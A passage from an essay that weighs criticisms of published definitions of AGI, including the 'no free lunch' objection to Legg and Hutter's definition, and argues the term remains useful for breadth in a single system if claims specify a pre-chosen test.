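Both can be right, because they use "general" differently. A general practitioner treats a wide range of illnesses but not every one, and people still accept the title. Goldfeder and colleagues fault seven published definitions of AGI. Their main objection to four of these is that the definitions use the word "general" but cover only some tasks. Removing that word would answer the objection without changing the definitions' requirements.

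They also say that a system good at everything computable is impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method is best for every problem. That theorem assumes all possible problems have equal weight. Legg and Hutter's definition, which they criticise on these grounds, gives simple environments far more weight than complex ones, so the theorem does not directly apply. The limits of finite computers are a stronger objection.

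A tester using the proposed replacement would still have to decide which people the system must exceed and which tasks are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition of usefulness to others and give no speed at which a system would qualify, although their standard may not need one as a measure of progress.

The best reason to keep the term AGI is that it refers to breadth in a single system. If one program writes code, another drafts legal briefs and a third follows films, together they can complete a list of named abilities even though each can do only one. Marcus and Brundage needed a special rule to exclude that outcome from their bet. Siegler, a technology writer, blames OpenAI and the Microsoft clause for much of the confusion around the term, which is an argument against putting it in contracts. Researchers can still use it for the aim Legg's group had in 2002, provided that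 anyone who claims to have reached AGI specifies the test and chose it before seeing the result.
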